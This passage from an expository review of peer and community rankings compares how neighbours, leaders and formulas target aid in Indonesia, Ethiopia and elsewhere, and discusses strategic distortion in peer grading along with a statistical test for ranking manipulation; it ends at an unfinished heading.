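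No characteristic of the raters convincingly predicted how accurate they were, so the researchers saw little to gain from choosing them differently. Raters were unreliable about their own households. The team asked a random half to include their own household in the ranking, and of those who did, 62% put themselves among the richest of their neighbours and only 22% among the poorest. Interviewers had told everyone that no gift depended on the answers, so raters probably exaggerated out of pride or embarrassment, not to gain something. The poorer half exaggerated more. Leaving out the self-rankings made the combined order somewhat better at identifying households below the median.

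Raters were less likely to rank households that had gone short of food for longer, and more likely to rank those with more assets. A combined ranking may therefore leave out some of the people an aid programme most wants to find. Treating every unranked household as poor would not have solved this, because unranked households were not significantly more likely than others to fall below the median.

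### Peers and leaders in Ethiopia

Aid programmes often rely on local leaders instead of ordinary neighbours. In 2023, Ranucci and colleagues compared rankings by leaders, by neighbours and by households themselves in 180 Ethiopian communities, most of them rural. In each village, about 20 sampled households each ranked the whole group, including themselves, from neediest to least needy. Separately, six community representatives, including a local official, a religious leader and a teacher or extension worker, discussed the same households and agreed on a single ranking. The researchers averaged the neighbours' rankings, about 16 for each household, and compared all three types of ranking with detailed survey data on 2,614 households.

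The table gives the rank correlations. The combined rankings multiply a household's positions on the separate lists and sort by the result.

| Ranking | Household's total spending | Spending per person | Assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The household itself | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Peers | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Leaders | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Peers and leaders combined | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| All three combined | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

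Leaders did slightly better than peers, and the difference was statistically significant for spending but not for assets. This may not mean that leaders know more. Leaders could discuss each case. The researchers had randomly assigned villages to four groups, and in three of them leaders worked from a list of criteria that included food security and assets. In three groups leaders also had real money to hand out, which gave them a reason to take care but also an opportunity to favour friends. Peers had none of these things, and the comparison can't separate the effects of each.

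All the correlations with spending per person are low, and peers did much worse on this measure than the Indonesian neighbours, whose combined ranking had a correlation of 0.37. Raters seem to overlook how many people a household has to feed. A family of eight that spends 160 birr a day has 20 for each person, while a couple that spends 80 has 40 each, yet neighbours may see the larger family as richer because it has more in total. Every kind of ranking in the study correlated more strongly with total spending than with spending per person, and most strongly with assets. The correlations were higher still for assets visible from outside.

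The benchmarks also limit how closely any ranking could match them. Households' ranks by food spending and by other spending had a correlation of only 0.42, or 0.33 using spending per person, so a neighbour's correlation of 0.24 is less poor than it looks.

Combining the three rankings raised the correlation with assets from 0.36 for leaders alone to 0.42, but added almost nothing for spending. Most of the gain came from including the self-rankings, even though they were the least accurate. This is probably because a household's mistakes about itself differ from its neighbours' mistakes about it, so the two partly cancel, whereas peers and leaders both judge the household from outside. Weighting each source by its average accuracy worked no better than multiplying the rank positions.

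One set of weights did much better, reaching a correlation of 0.63 with visible assets. For each household, it gave most weight to whichever source came closest to the survey. But an organiser can only calculate those weights with the survey result, which would make the rankings unnecessary, so the smaller gain is the realistic one.

The rankings were quite inaccurate in herding communities, where social and cultural norms make ranking neighbours difficult. They were more accurate in places that had suffered conflict or drought, which is useful because surveys are hardest to carry out there. This is consistent with what Trachtman and colleagues found about recent shocks in Central Java, since a drought that hits a whole district is easier to see than one family's lost job.

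### Bangladesh, Honduras, Peru and Liberia

Studies in other countries have found similar results. Ranucci and colleagues cite a 2025 study in Bangladesh by Aiken and co-authors that found limited agreement between community rankings and survey measures. In Liberia, according to Dupas and colleagues, Beaman and co-authors found little evidence that city residents could judge whether randomly chosen members of their community were poor. But when the same residents chose who should receive transfers, they did modestly better than chance. People may be able to name a few poor households they know well even if they can't judge whether a random one is poor.

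Karlan and Thuysbaert's *Targeting Ultra-Poor Households in Honduras and Peru* reports more favourable results, but for a different procedure. Villagers ranked households by wealth, and a household survey then verified the result. This two-step method performed similarly to two indices based on housing and other easily observed facts. All three were most accurate for the poorest and richest households and gave mixed results for those in the middle. Because the survey could correct the villagers' mistakes, the study doesn't show how accurate the villagers were alone. It does suggest that an organiser who can afford the survey should choose among the three methods mainly by cost.

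### Why cities, near-equals and the middle are hard

The most obvious reason for the failure in Abidjan is that people don't stay long enough to get to know one another. Of the raters, 17% had arrived in the neighbourhood within the past year and only 6% had been born there. Urban neighbourhoods in the study were also almost four times the size of an average Indonesian hamlet. Size made a modest difference in Indonesia too, where hamlets with 27 more households had error rates 2 to 3 points higher.

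Another reason, Dupas and colleagues suggest, is that households try to look average. Better-off families may hide their income to avoid requests for help, and poor ones may keep up appearances to avoid stigma. Of the raters who called their own household poor, 53% believed that other people didn't see it that way. If many households succeed in hiding their position, their neighbours will make the same mistakes.

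Households that are almost equally poor are hard to rank because a small error is enough to reverse their order. In Abidjan, raters comparing two households with similar scores on the ten-question index did no better than chance. When the gap was among the largest 20% or 10% of all pairs, they were right 58 to 60% of the time. If each rater is right 60% of the time, a majority of three independent raters would be right 65% of the time and a majority of eleven 75%. But the average compared pair in Abidjan had only about two reports, and raters reached 60% only for very unequal households. The areas contained plenty of inequality, so similar incomes can't be the main explanation for the poor results.

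Households in the middle of the distribution are also hard to rank because their incomes are close together. If log income is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the poorest of nine households is typically about 0.55 below the next poorest, while the fourth and fifth poorest are about 0.27 apart. A rater whose errors in judging log income have a standard deviation of 0.5 would reverse the poorest pair about 22% of the time and the middle pair about 35% of the time. There is slight evidence of this pattern in the Abidjan results, where confidence intervals are tighter for the households that raters placed highest.

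How much this matters depends on where a programme sets its cutoff. Neighbours have their best chance of getting it right when a programme pays only the poorest tenth of households, because incomes near that cutoff are relatively far apart. If it pays the poorest 40%, many households have incomes close to the cutoff, and raters will put many of them on the wrong side. Each of those mistakes does less harm, since the family left out is usually only slightly poorer than the family let in. Counting all targeting errors equally therefore makes a broad programme look worse than it is.

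## When raters agree with each other but not with the benchmark

In the accuracy figures for neighbours' rankings, every disagreement with a survey counts as the neighbours' mistake. This is fair only if the rankings and the survey measure the same thing. Neighbours who agree with one another but not with the survey may share an error, or they may mean something different by "poor".

Agreement is also a bad guide to accuracy. Suppose each rater's report is the sum of a household's true position, an error that all the raters share, and an error of the rater's own. If these have variances of 1, ω² and σ² and are unrelated, the correlation between two raters is

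$$\frac{1+\omega^2}{1+\omega^2+\sigma^2}$$

and the average of a very large panel correlates with the truth at 1/√(1 + ω²). In a village with σ² = 0.5 and no shared error, two raters correlate at 0.67 and a large panel is almost perfect. If ω² rises to 1, two raters correlate at 0.80, but no panel can do better than 0.71. The raters now agree more and are less accurate, which is also the weakness of treating students' consensus as the true grade.

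Raters who share a standard that differs from the benchmark's can produce the same numbers as raters who share an error. If villagers count the ability to survive a bad harvest as part of wealth and the survey does not, that ability takes the place of the shared error in the formula. A statistician who has only the reports and one survey can't tell a different standard from a shared error.

### A formula, a meeting and a mixture

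The main evidence comes from the Indonesian experiment with the $3 payment. Alatas and colleagues randomly assigned 640 hamlets to three ways of choosing the recipients. In 209 hamlets, government enumerators went door to door and recorded 49 facts about each household, such as its wall type, vehicles and the education of its head. A formula fitted to earlier surveys used these facts to predict each household's spending per person, and the households with the lowest predictions got the money. Economists call this a proxy means test. In 214 hamlets, villagers agreed on a ranking of households at a meeting, and the lowest-ranked households got the money. The other 217 used a hybrid, in which enumerators applied the formula only to the households that the meeting had ranked lowest, checking one and a half times as many households as there were payments.

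The benchmark was a survey of spending per person, with a poverty line of about $2 a day after adjusting for local prices. The formula explained only about 48% of the variation in spending in the data used to build it, but it still matched the benchmark slightly better than the villagers did.

| Households wrongly included or excluded | Formula | Meeting | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 33% | 33% |
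| Richer half of the non-poor | 13% | 16% | 15% |
| Poorer half of the non-poor | 23% | 30% | 28% |
| Less poor half of the poor | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| Poorest half of the poor | 48% | 47% | 47% |

The overall gap of about 3 percentage points is a tenth of the formula's error rate and is significant only at the 10% level. It comes mostly from households near the poverty line. The meetings identified the very poor as well as the formula did, and perhaps slightly better. In a simulation, monthly payments of about $10 lowered the poverty rate from 33.9% to 31.5% when the formula chose the recipients, and to 32.0% when the meetings did.

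### Leaders and tiredness

Local leaders might have steered the meetings to favor their friends. To test this, the researchers limited half of the meetings to at most seven people chosen by the hamlet head, such as teachers and religious leaders, and tried to bring everyone to the other half. Error rates in the two kinds of meeting differed by less than half a percentage point. Leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to receive the payment in meeting hamlets than in formula hamlets.

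Tiredness may have mattered more. The facilitators shuffled the household cards, so any effect of a household's position in the order is error. Where the meeting alone decided, the last household was 5.6 percentage points more likely to be misclassified than the first. If errors rose evenly through the meeting, the average household's error rate was 2.8 points higher than the first household's, which is nearly the whole gap between the meetings and the formula.

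This estimate is uncertain (p = 0.11). Tiredness also doesn't explain the gap in the hybrid hamlets, which was just as large even though the order made no difference there.

### The case for a different standard

Alatas and colleagues think the villagers mostly applied their own idea of poverty. The researchers compared each hamlet's final ranking with the spending survey and with the private rankings and self-assessments that interviewers had collected before the meetings. The table gives the rank correlations.

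| Benchmark | Formula | Meeting | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per person | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Hamlet head's private ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Households' own assessments | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The meetings moved the ranking away from spending and towards what people thought of one another and of themselves. That standard seems to be widely shared. Evening meetings drew fewer women than afternoon meetings but produced similar results. Leaders' meetings and open meetings also produced similar results.

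The villagers also knew things about spending that the formula did not capture. When two households had the same formula score but one was ten percentiles higher in actual spending, neighbours ranked the higher spender 1.3 percentiles higher on average. At equal spending per person, villagers at the meetings ranked widows about 11 percentiles poorer, and ranked households with relatives among the leaders, or with more of their savings in a bank, as better off. These departures from spending make sense, since a family with rich relatives, for example, has less to fear from a bad year.

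The private rankings are weaker evidence than they look because they came from the same community as the meetings. A neighbour who overrates a family because of its large house will do so on both occasions, so the correlation of 0.75 would be high under either reading. Households' own assessments are better evidence because a household knows its own circumstances, although it may also judge itself by its house and land. Alatas and colleagues concede that villagers may use a household head's schooling as a visible sign of low spending and give it too much weight.

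Household size is harder to interpret. At equal spending per person, villagers ranked larger families as better off, which the researchers attribute to economies of scale, since eight people can share a house. But the effect is very large. A 10% increase in household size raised a family's rank by 78% as much as a 10% increase in spending per person in the meetings, and by 93% as much in the private rankings. The two would count equally if raters looked only at a household's total spending. Taken literally, the meeting rankings imply that a family of eight needs only about a third more money than a couple to be equally well off.

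Errors in the spending survey exaggerate this pattern by weakening the measured effect of spending. Even so, neighbours may notice how much a household spends but forget how many people it feeds, as the Ethiopian raters seemed to do. The best argument against this is that households' own assessments show a similar ratio, 84%, and people know the size of their own household.

### Why satisfaction does not settle it

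Villagers liked the meetings. Comment boxes in meeting hamlets held 0.6 complaints on average, compared with 1.7 in formula hamlets. Among households interviewed afterwards in Central Java, 88% agreed with the list of recipients in meeting hamlets and 67% in formula hamlets. Hybrid hamlets fell in between.

People might have been satisfied because they took part, or because they thought the right families had received the money. Wiegand (2020), in *Welfare Measurement and Poverty Targeting Based on Participatory Wealth Rankings*, used the same data to separate these explanations. Wiegand estimated from the villagers' rankings how much weight they gave to each household characteristic, then used the weights to score households everywhere, including in hamlets that held no meeting. People were more satisfied where the money had gone to households that were poor by this score. How accurately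 the money was targeted by this score explained satisfaction better than how accurately it was targeted by predicted spending, even in hamlets without meetings. After accounting for accuracy by this score, Wiegand found no clear sign that the meetings themselves made people more satisfied.

This is good evidence that villagers share a view of who is poor, but it doesn't show that the view is correct. If they all overestimate the wealth of the family in the large house, they will be content with a list that leaves that family out.

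A benchmark that doesn't rely on opinion is more useful here. In *Harnessing local knowledge to target transfers at the poorest households*, Trachtman describes reanalysing the experiment using an estimate of how much each household would gain from a little extra money. By this measure, the meetings and the hybrid did as well as the formula or better. So some of the villagers' departures from the spending benchmark identified families who would gain more from the money.

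### Asking for exactly what the survey measured

At the 2012 study's meetings, the facilitator spent 15 minutes helping villagers list what distinguishes poor households from wealthy ones, then asked them who was "better off". The facilitator did not ask them to order households by spending, whereas Trachtman and colleagues did ask for that ordering.

Trachtman's *Are our neighbors really that nosy?* is an early account of the experiment, which involved 300 randomly chosen families in 10 rice-farming communities in Central Java. Each participant ranked the same ten families four times. One ranking was from "poorest" to "richest", with neither word defined, and a random number of the families ranked poorest received $1. The other three were by food spending per person, need for extra money, and assets, and participants earned more the closer their order was to the survey's.

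Villagers were paid to rank spending, but their rankings of spending and need still matched the survey poorly, and significantly worse than their rankings of assets did. This is evidence against the explanation that they know who spends least but define poverty differently. Each participant's poverty ranking was also nearly the same as their asset ranking, with an average correlation of 0.89, and people mostly justified it by who owned land.

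Participants also knew little about other families' recent misfortunes. Interviewers asked each participant whether three randomly chosen families had recently suffered a shock, such as a poor harvest or a death. In 43% of cases the participant didn't know, and the remaining answers were no better than guesses. Yet participants said they knew 13 of 20 randomly chosen local families very well.

The published paper also concludes that villagers chose recipients mostly by perceived differences in overall wealth. Both readings of the Indonesian gap are therefore partly right. Judging poverty by a lack of land and other assets is reasonable for a programme against long-term poverty. But if the aim is to reach families in sudden trouble, the resulting ranking is a shared error, because villagers could not identify current hardship when asked about it directly.

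There is slight evidence of this in the 2012 data. At equal spending, households that had recently lost income ranked themselves slightly lower, while their neighbours' rankings of them hardly changed, though the difference could be due to chance.

Errors in the benchmarks may explain part of the poor match. People recall a week's food spending less exactly than they count cows or motorbikes, so even a well-informed neighbour would match a spending survey less closely than an asset survey. Benchmark errors would explain the poor match on shocks only if families also misreported their own shocks. The communities were socially homogeneous and all lay in one regency.

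### Higher stakes and a whole country

A payment of $3 gives people little reason to rank carefully, or to cheat. *Community Targeting at Scale* (Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, 2025) examines two larger Indonesian programmes. Four of the five researchers behind the 2012 study worked on this study too.

In 2010 and 2011, the government expanded a cash programme for poor families with children that was worth almost $1,000 over six years. The researchers randomly assigned 200 villages to a formula and 100 to community meetings. The meetings started with the formula's list, which covered about three-quarters of the places, and villagers could add and remove names. The national programme began in April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Village governments could spend part of their budgets on cash for households that received no other aid. Local committees drew up the lists, and public meetings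 reviewed them.

| | Original experiment | High-stakes experiment | National programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value per household | $3 | about $970 | up to $186 |
| Households chosen | 3,887 | 6,320 | about 8 million |
| Fall in the odds of being chosen when spending doubles | 59% | 68% | 38% |
| Extra spending per person of those chosen, compared with a simulated formula's choices | 6% | 10% | 13% |

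Raising the stakes did not stop villagers from favouring the poor. The 38% for the national programme is low partly because the programme excluded people who already received aid, often the poorest. The figure is 56% when all government aid is counted.

The last row probably overstates how well the formula works, because Sumarto and colleagues simulated it with asset data collected at the same time as the spending data. In 2020, Indonesia's real formula relied on a 2015 census. In the high-stakes experiment, the recipients that villagers chose spent only 4% more than those the real formula chose, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

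Villagers' choices again differed from the spending benchmark in the same direction. Among households alike in spending and other characteristics, widowhood more than doubled the odds of being chosen in the original experiment and raised them by about a third in the national programme. All the programmes also favoured households that spent a larger share of their budget on food.

Sumarto and colleagues argue that this was a deliberate choice to follow local ideas of poverty. In the high-stakes experiment, the recipients chosen at meetings stood about 6 percentiles lower in their neighbours' earlier private rankings than those the formula chose. They say poor information or capture by leaders would have made the meetings' choices match those rankings less closely. This argument works against capture, since a leader who diverts money to friends goes against what the neighbours think, but it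 doesn't rule out errors the neighbours share, which would appear both in the private rankings and at the meeting.

Satisfaction also followed a different pattern when more money was involved. People in the meeting villages were happier with the process than people in the formula villages, but named about as many missing households. This fits Wiegand's result less well than the original experiment did, although the two lists probably overlapped because the meetings started from the formula's choices.

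### How to separate error from a different standard

An organiser can ask raters for several precisely defined rankings of the same households and compare each with its own benchmark. For example, villagers might rank ten families by last week's food spending per person, by assets, and by how well they would cope with a failed harvest. If each ranking matches its own benchmark best, the villagers can tell the three criteria apart, and their answer to "who is poorest?" reflects a standard of their own. If the three rankings are nearly identical and match only the asset survey, the villagers are using assets as a stand-in for the other two criteria.

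Alatas and colleagues recognized that the ideal test would be to ask people the formula's questions about their neighbours, such as whether a family owns a refrigerator, but decided against it because households might have felt they were informing on one another. Rankings are less intrusive, and paying for accuracy, as Trachtman and colleagues did, gives people a reason to answer the question asked.

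The organiser also needs to know how reliable each benchmark is, because even a villager with perfect knowledge would not match a noisy survey exactly. Surveying some households twice would show how much of the mismatch comes from the survey.

Benchmarks with different weaknesses are especially helpful. Devpolicy Blog's *Who gets help and why* (2026) reports fieldwork by John McCarthy and colleagues on the programme from the high-stakes experiment. In two case studies, the programme reached only 44% and 23% of the households that villagers ranked as poor. McCarthy blames the official poverty measure, but that mismatch alone could equally come from the villagers' errors. His finding that most families short of food received nothing is stronger evidence for his view, because it doesn't depend on the villagers' ranking.

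The same test works when students agree about which designs are "creative" but the teacher disagrees. The teacher can ask them to score separately how unusual and how attractive each design is. If the unusualness scores match the teacher's creativity grades, the students had interpreted "creative" differently, and a clearer rubric should close most of the gap. If they don't match, the students probably can't yet recognise what the teacher is looking for, and they need practice on graded examples before their scores count.

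## Telling deliberate distortion from honest error

A single grade does not show whether an error was honest, so an organiser who suspects deliberate distortion has to look at the rater's other grades. Suppose three students each grade an essay ten points below its true score. One marks everybody harshly, one is erratic, and one wants to finish ahead of the essay's author. The table shows how far each of their grades is from the true score.

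| Grader | Closest rival | Another rival | Friend | Stranger | Another stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Erratic | −10 | +6 | −4 | +9 | −1 |
| Strategic | −10 | −8 | +7 | 0 | +1 |

A grader's bias is the same for everyone they mark, and honest random error is unrelated to what the grader stands to gain. Strategic errors are concentrated in the marks given to close competitors and friends.

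### How many reports it takes

The basic model of a grade needs one more term to describe this:

$$y_{ij} = s_i + b_j - g\,r_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here r is 1 if the author of submission i competes with grader j and 0 otherwise, and g is how many points the grader takes off a rival's work. Subtracting the grader's average error on non-rivals' work from their average error on rivals' work removes the grader's bias and leaves −g plus noise.

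A single grader's marks are usually too noisy to reveal deliberate distortion. If a student grades two rivals and three others, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the average errors for the two groups has a standard deviation of 10√(1/2 + 1/3), or about 9 points. A student who takes five points off every rival is therefore hard to tell from an honest one, even if the organiser knows all the true scores.

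Averaging over 100 such graders reduces the noise to 0.9 points, so a five-point markdown by the whole class would be obvious. But if only one grader in ten does this, the average markdown is half a point, and it takes about 1,300 graders for that to be two standard errors from zero. Researchers can therefore often show that a group distorts its reports without being able to identify who does it.

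### Colleagues who compete for promotion

Huang, Shum and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment*, looked for this pattern in a Chinese professional service firm. Every year from 2010 to 2014, employees rated everyone in their department, including themselves, from 0 to 10. The data include 7,778 ratings and 153 employees. (Olckers and Walsh's survey lists 432 employees, which matches the number of yearly self-assessments.) To qualify for promotion, an employee had to be rated in the top half of employees of the same rank in their department and meet objective requirements such as attendance and project experience.

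Colleagues of the same rank compete for promotion, and the greatest threat is a rival who has met the objective requirements. The researchers compared ratings of the same employees before and after they met these requirements. The table gives the estimates, in points relative to the rating that an unqualified employee got from colleagues of other ranks.

| Person rated | Rated by other ranks | Rated by the same rank |
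|---|---|---|
| Not yet qualified | 0 | +0.44 |
| Qualified | +0.17 | +0.11 |

Meeting the requirements raised an employee's ratings from colleagues of other ranks by 0.17 points but lowered those from colleagues of the same rank by 0.33. Neither a harsh or generous temperament nor random error would produce this reversal. However, same-rank colleagues rated qualified rivals only 0.06 points lower than other ranks did. Most of the distortion was generosity towards people who were not yet a threat. Huang and colleagues suggest this generosity may have served to mask the low ratings of qualified rivals.

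An innocent explanation is still possible, since colleagues may expect more of someone who has qualified. The estimates also do not adjust for how generous each rater was.

The damage to promotions is hard to see in averages because one person's loss in a ranking is another's gain. When the researchers simulated promotions without the same-rank ratings, the average chance of promotion hardly changed, but individual chances changed with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. For 47% of employees, the chance did not change.

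### Envelopes and pictures

Laboratory experiments can vary what a rater stands to gain while keeping everything else the same. In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007), 160 students in groups of eight spent 30 minutes printing letters and addressing envelopes by hand. Each student then counted the envelopes of the other seven and rated the quality of one envelope from each person on a scale from 0 to 1. A postal worker with no stake in the result did the same to provide a benchmark.

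Some groups earned a piece rate of about $1 an envelope, adjusted for quality. Others also competed for a $25 bonus. In one version of the contest only the supervisor's assessment counted, and in another it was averaged with the rivals' reports. In the second version, a selfish student should have reported zero envelopes of zero quality for everybody else.

Only nine of roughly 280 reports put a rival's count at zero. Fewer than half of the counts matched the postal worker's, compared with almost 80% under piece rates, but students systematically undercounted only rivals who had produced more than they had. They were more willing to underrate quality, which is harder to check. When two students had produced the same number of envelopes, the rater put the other's quality about 0.19 below the postal worker's rating, whereas raters under piece rates put it 0.04 above.

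In the contest where rivals' reports did not count, students gained nothing by underrating one another, but they still rated an equally productive rival's quality about 0.10 too low. This is the most difficult result for anyone trying to identify lies. Their combined reports understated rivals' output by about one quality-adjusted envelope, compared with two when the reports counted. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that emotion accounts for about 47% of the sabotage and calculation for the rest. The split is rough, because the gap of one envelope was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), but it suggests that some people mark down rivals without meaning to cheat.

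In the version published in 2010, which had 224 participants, Carpenter and colleagues also found that students worked less when they expected rivals to sabotage them. Under such a scheme, both dishonest reports and the fear of them can therefore reduce effort.

*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) reports an experiment that separates the effect of rivalry on reviewers' scores from the effect of taste. The 144 participants drew pictures on a computer, chose an exhibition to submit to, and each scored three other pictures per round from 0 to 10. In one condition, every exhibited picture earned a fixed reward. In the other, the successful artists divided the reward, so reviewers gained by keeping out pictures submitted to the same exhibition as their own. Reviewers marked down these direct competitors when the reward was divided, but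 according to Olckers and Walsh they gave competitors and others similar scores when it was fixed. People who choose the same exhibition may well share tastes, but they would in both conditions, so taste cannot explain the difference.

The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, an account by one of the experimenters, adds that the marking down also made reviewers disagree more with one another. An organiser who saw only the disagreement would probably blame careless reviewing. Outside evaluators checked quality with 23,627 ratings. Competition led to more rejections but did not improve the average quality of the pictures shown, because reviewers also rejected more good ones.

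Such markdowns are more likely to change who wins when a contest is close. In *Strategic Behavior in Contests with Ability Heterogeneous Agents*, Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2019) studied more than 38 million ratings in 511 real contests. They estimate that strategic rating might have influenced the outcome of up to 12% of all contests and 25% of close ones.

### Why most liars stay close to the truth

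Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert (2024), in *Peer Evaluation Tournaments*, offer an explanation for this restraint. In their model, people want to win but dislike being seen as cheats, so they exaggerate only until the shame of an undeserved win outweighs the prize. When quality is hard to judge, others cannot be sure a winner cheated, so players can exaggerate more. This fits the envelope experiment, where students distorted quality ratings more readily than counts.

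In one experiment, 140 people in groups of five listed unusual uses for a piece of paper, then scored everyone's list from 0 to 10, including their own. The person with the highest total won about $50. The best strategy was to give oneself 10 and everyone else 0, but only eight people (5.7%) did so. On average, people gave their own list 7.14 and the others 4.32.

The 2.8-point gap measures more than lying, because people also sincerely overrate themselves, as some of the Coursera students probably did. The same doubt applies to the Chinese firm, where an employee's own ratings would have placed them 6.5 percentile points higher in the department than the actual result.

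The reports were still informative. The player with the best list by an independent measure won 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random draw, and the player with the worst list never won. Telling players that everyone would see the independent ranking afterwards should have discouraged cheating, but it did not significantly increase how often the best player won, though the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect.

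### Favouring friends and relatives

Raters may also distort reports to help other people, as Indian entrepreneurs did for friends and relatives when business grants were at stake. Village chiefs in Malawi could do the same when they choose which households receive subsidies for food and farm supplies. *Decentralization and efficiency of subsidy targeting* (Basurto, Dupas and Robinson, 2020) compared the chiefs' choices with repeated surveys of households' needs and misfortunes. Chiefs favoured relatives, but this misdirected the subsidies only slightly.

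The chiefs also gave farm supplies to households that would harvest more with them. In their working paper, Basurto and colleagues find that this allocation was more productive than one based on a proxy means test could have been. The chiefs' departures from a poverty ranking were therefore partly sensible, because families in these villages commonly share what they have. The chiefs directed supplies to productive households mainly in villages where sharing was above the median. Where families share less, a poor household gains little from a neighbour's better harvest.

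Olckers and Walsh also describe Vera-Cossio's study of 710 residents in Thailand, where committees of villagers decided who got government loans. People with social ties to the committee were more likely to receive one. Citing the Malawian study and one of Indonesian aid programmes, Olckers and Walsh argue that a scheme with some favouritism can still be the best available, because the usual alternative, an outside committee, may cost more and choose recipients less well.

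A personal connection between the rater and the winner is weak evidence of favouritism, because people also tend to know more about those close to them, as in the Indonesian hamlets. Better knowledge reduces both overrating and underrating, so a well-informed rater will sometimes place a friend lower than other raters do, whereas favouritism moves friends up on average. An organiser who has a benchmark should therefore check whether raters place friends too high on average, not just how often friends win.

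Partial rankings can look like favouritism even when raters are honest. If a rater names only the poor families they know, and the programme treats everyone else as ineligible, most of the aid will go to the rater's acquaintances.

### Testing rankings for manipulation

An organiser can look for raters who give everybody low scores by comparing their scores with a truthful reference. This comparison does not work for rankings, where the lie that benefits a rater depends on the rater's own standing.

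Suppose a rater whose work is worth 10 ranks four others worth 16, 12, 7 and 2. The honest order is 16, 12, 7, 2. An effective dishonest ranking puts the closest competitors last by ordering the others from farthest from 10 to nearest, which gives 2, 16, 7, 12. Reversing the honest order is less effective because it puts the 16 last, though the rater had little chance of overtaking it, and moves the 7 up to second.

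Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, built a test on this dependence. It asks whether raters' rankings help their own work more than chance would explain, and has three steps:

1. For each rater, take the final place of the rater's own work and subtract the average place it would have had if the rater had ranked at random. A negative number means that the ranking helped. Add these numbers across all raters.
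2. Keep every ranking as it is but reassign the authors at random, so that each rater counts as the author of some work that the rater did not rank. Calculate the total again, and repeat this many times.
3. Compare the real total with the reassigned ones. With 100 reassignments and a 5% limit on false alarms, the organiser concludes that there was manipulation if no more than five of the reassigned totals are as low as the real one.

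For example, if a rater's work finishes ninth but would have had an average place of 9.6 with a random ranking, the rater contributes −0.6. Twenty such raters total −12. If only two of the 100 reassigned totals are that low, the organiser has evidence of manipulation.

Honest raters would have submitted the same rankings whichever work was their own, so if everyone is honest, the real authorship is just one more random assignment and its total should not stand out. Stelmakh and colleagues prove that the chance of a false alarm stays within the chosen limit, whatever rule combines the rankings and without any assumption about how people cheat.

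The proof requires that the organiser assign works to raters at random, which many courses already do, and that the honest errors in a rater's ranking be unrelated to the rater's own work. Peer grading breaks the second condition, because better students tend to grade more reliably. In simulations with that pattern, false alarms still stayed within 5%, because the students with the best work have the most to gain from a reversed ranking, but when honest they submit rankings especially close to the true order.

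Honest errors could also cause false alarms if they are related to the rater's own work in other ways. A student who sincerely undervalues essays that resemble their own would produce the same pattern as a saboteur, as would the students in the envelope experiment who marked down rivals for no gain. A positive result therefore means that the rankings served the raters' interests, but it doesn't establish that the raters intended this.

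### Fifty-five students who were told to cheat

Stelmakh and colleagues studied how people manipulate rankings by running a game with 55 students from a graduate course at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student played one of 20 contestants with a value from 1 to 20, saw the values of four others and ranked them. The average of the ranks decided the final order, and the researchers told the students to rank in whatever way would improve their own place. In the first four rounds, the other contestants were computer players who ranked honestly, and the students received feedback after each round and a hint after the second. In the fifth round, the students played against one another.

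The table shows the two most common strategies and the share of students who used each, among those whose strategy the researchers could classify. It also shows how often the test detected manipulation in 1,000 random groups of 20 students. One version of the test used only the players' rankings, and the other also used impartial rankings, such as a teacher could supply.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
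|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed the honest order | 50% | 33% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| Put the closest competitors last | 37% | 53% | 93% | 96% | 78% |
| Detected with impartial rankings | 61% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 9% |
| Detected without them | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

In the first round, half of the students chose the reversal, which gains nothing on average. These were graduate students trying to cheat, so many raters in an ordinary class or village would probably do no better. But after three rounds of practice, almost everyone had found the lie that works. An organiser who relies on that lie being hard to find is therefore safer with a one-off ranking than with a weekly one.

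### What the test misses

The test detects only manipulation that helps the manipulator. A reversed ranking distorts the result as much as a clever one but does not help the student who submits it, so the test cannot detect it. This also explains why the test did poorly without impartial rankings. In round 4, nearly everyone was cheating in a way that would have worked against honest opponents, but the test checked whether each false ranking helped against the other students' false rankings, and it no longer did. The test detected manipulation in 1% of the groups, fewer than a rule that flagged groups at random 5% of the time.

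Impartial rankings solve this by measuring each rater's ranking as if everyone else were honest. In simulations, the test still worked even when the impartial rankings reversed two contestants three points apart about a quarter of the time. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute the low detection rate in round 5 to an unlucky assignment of contestants, because the same strategies were detectable on average over 1,000 simulated assignments. But a real course has only one such assignment each time and could be equally unlucky.

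The detection rates come from groups of 20 in which nearly everybody cheated as much as possible. A rater who swaps two essays of almost equal quality, or ranks one rival a single place too low, barely changes the rank of their own work, and a few such raters would be indistinguishable from honest ones. An organiser can gain statistical power by combining several runs of a course. The version of the test without impartial rankings suits this best because it needs only the reports already collected.

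The result also applies to the group, not to any one rater. Stelmakh and colleagues consider this an advantage because the test cannot support accusations against individuals, but they warn that applying it to a selected part of a class could lead to discriminatory claims.

An organiser can use the same test to look for favouritism by replacing authorship with a list of each rater's friends or relatives. This works only if the organiser knows who they are, which teachers of large online courses rarely do and outsiders running an aid programme may not. Raters who agree to praise one another's work are even harder to find, and Olckers and Walsh cite evidence of this difficulty from academic peer review.

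## What happens when disagreement is punished

A test for manipulation examines reports that raters have already made, and it doesn't identify individual manipulators. An organiser who wants to deter false reports can instead compare raters' reports and penalise raters who disagree. This works very well if raters never make mistakes, but if they do, most of the penalties can fall on honest people.

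### When a conflict proves a lie

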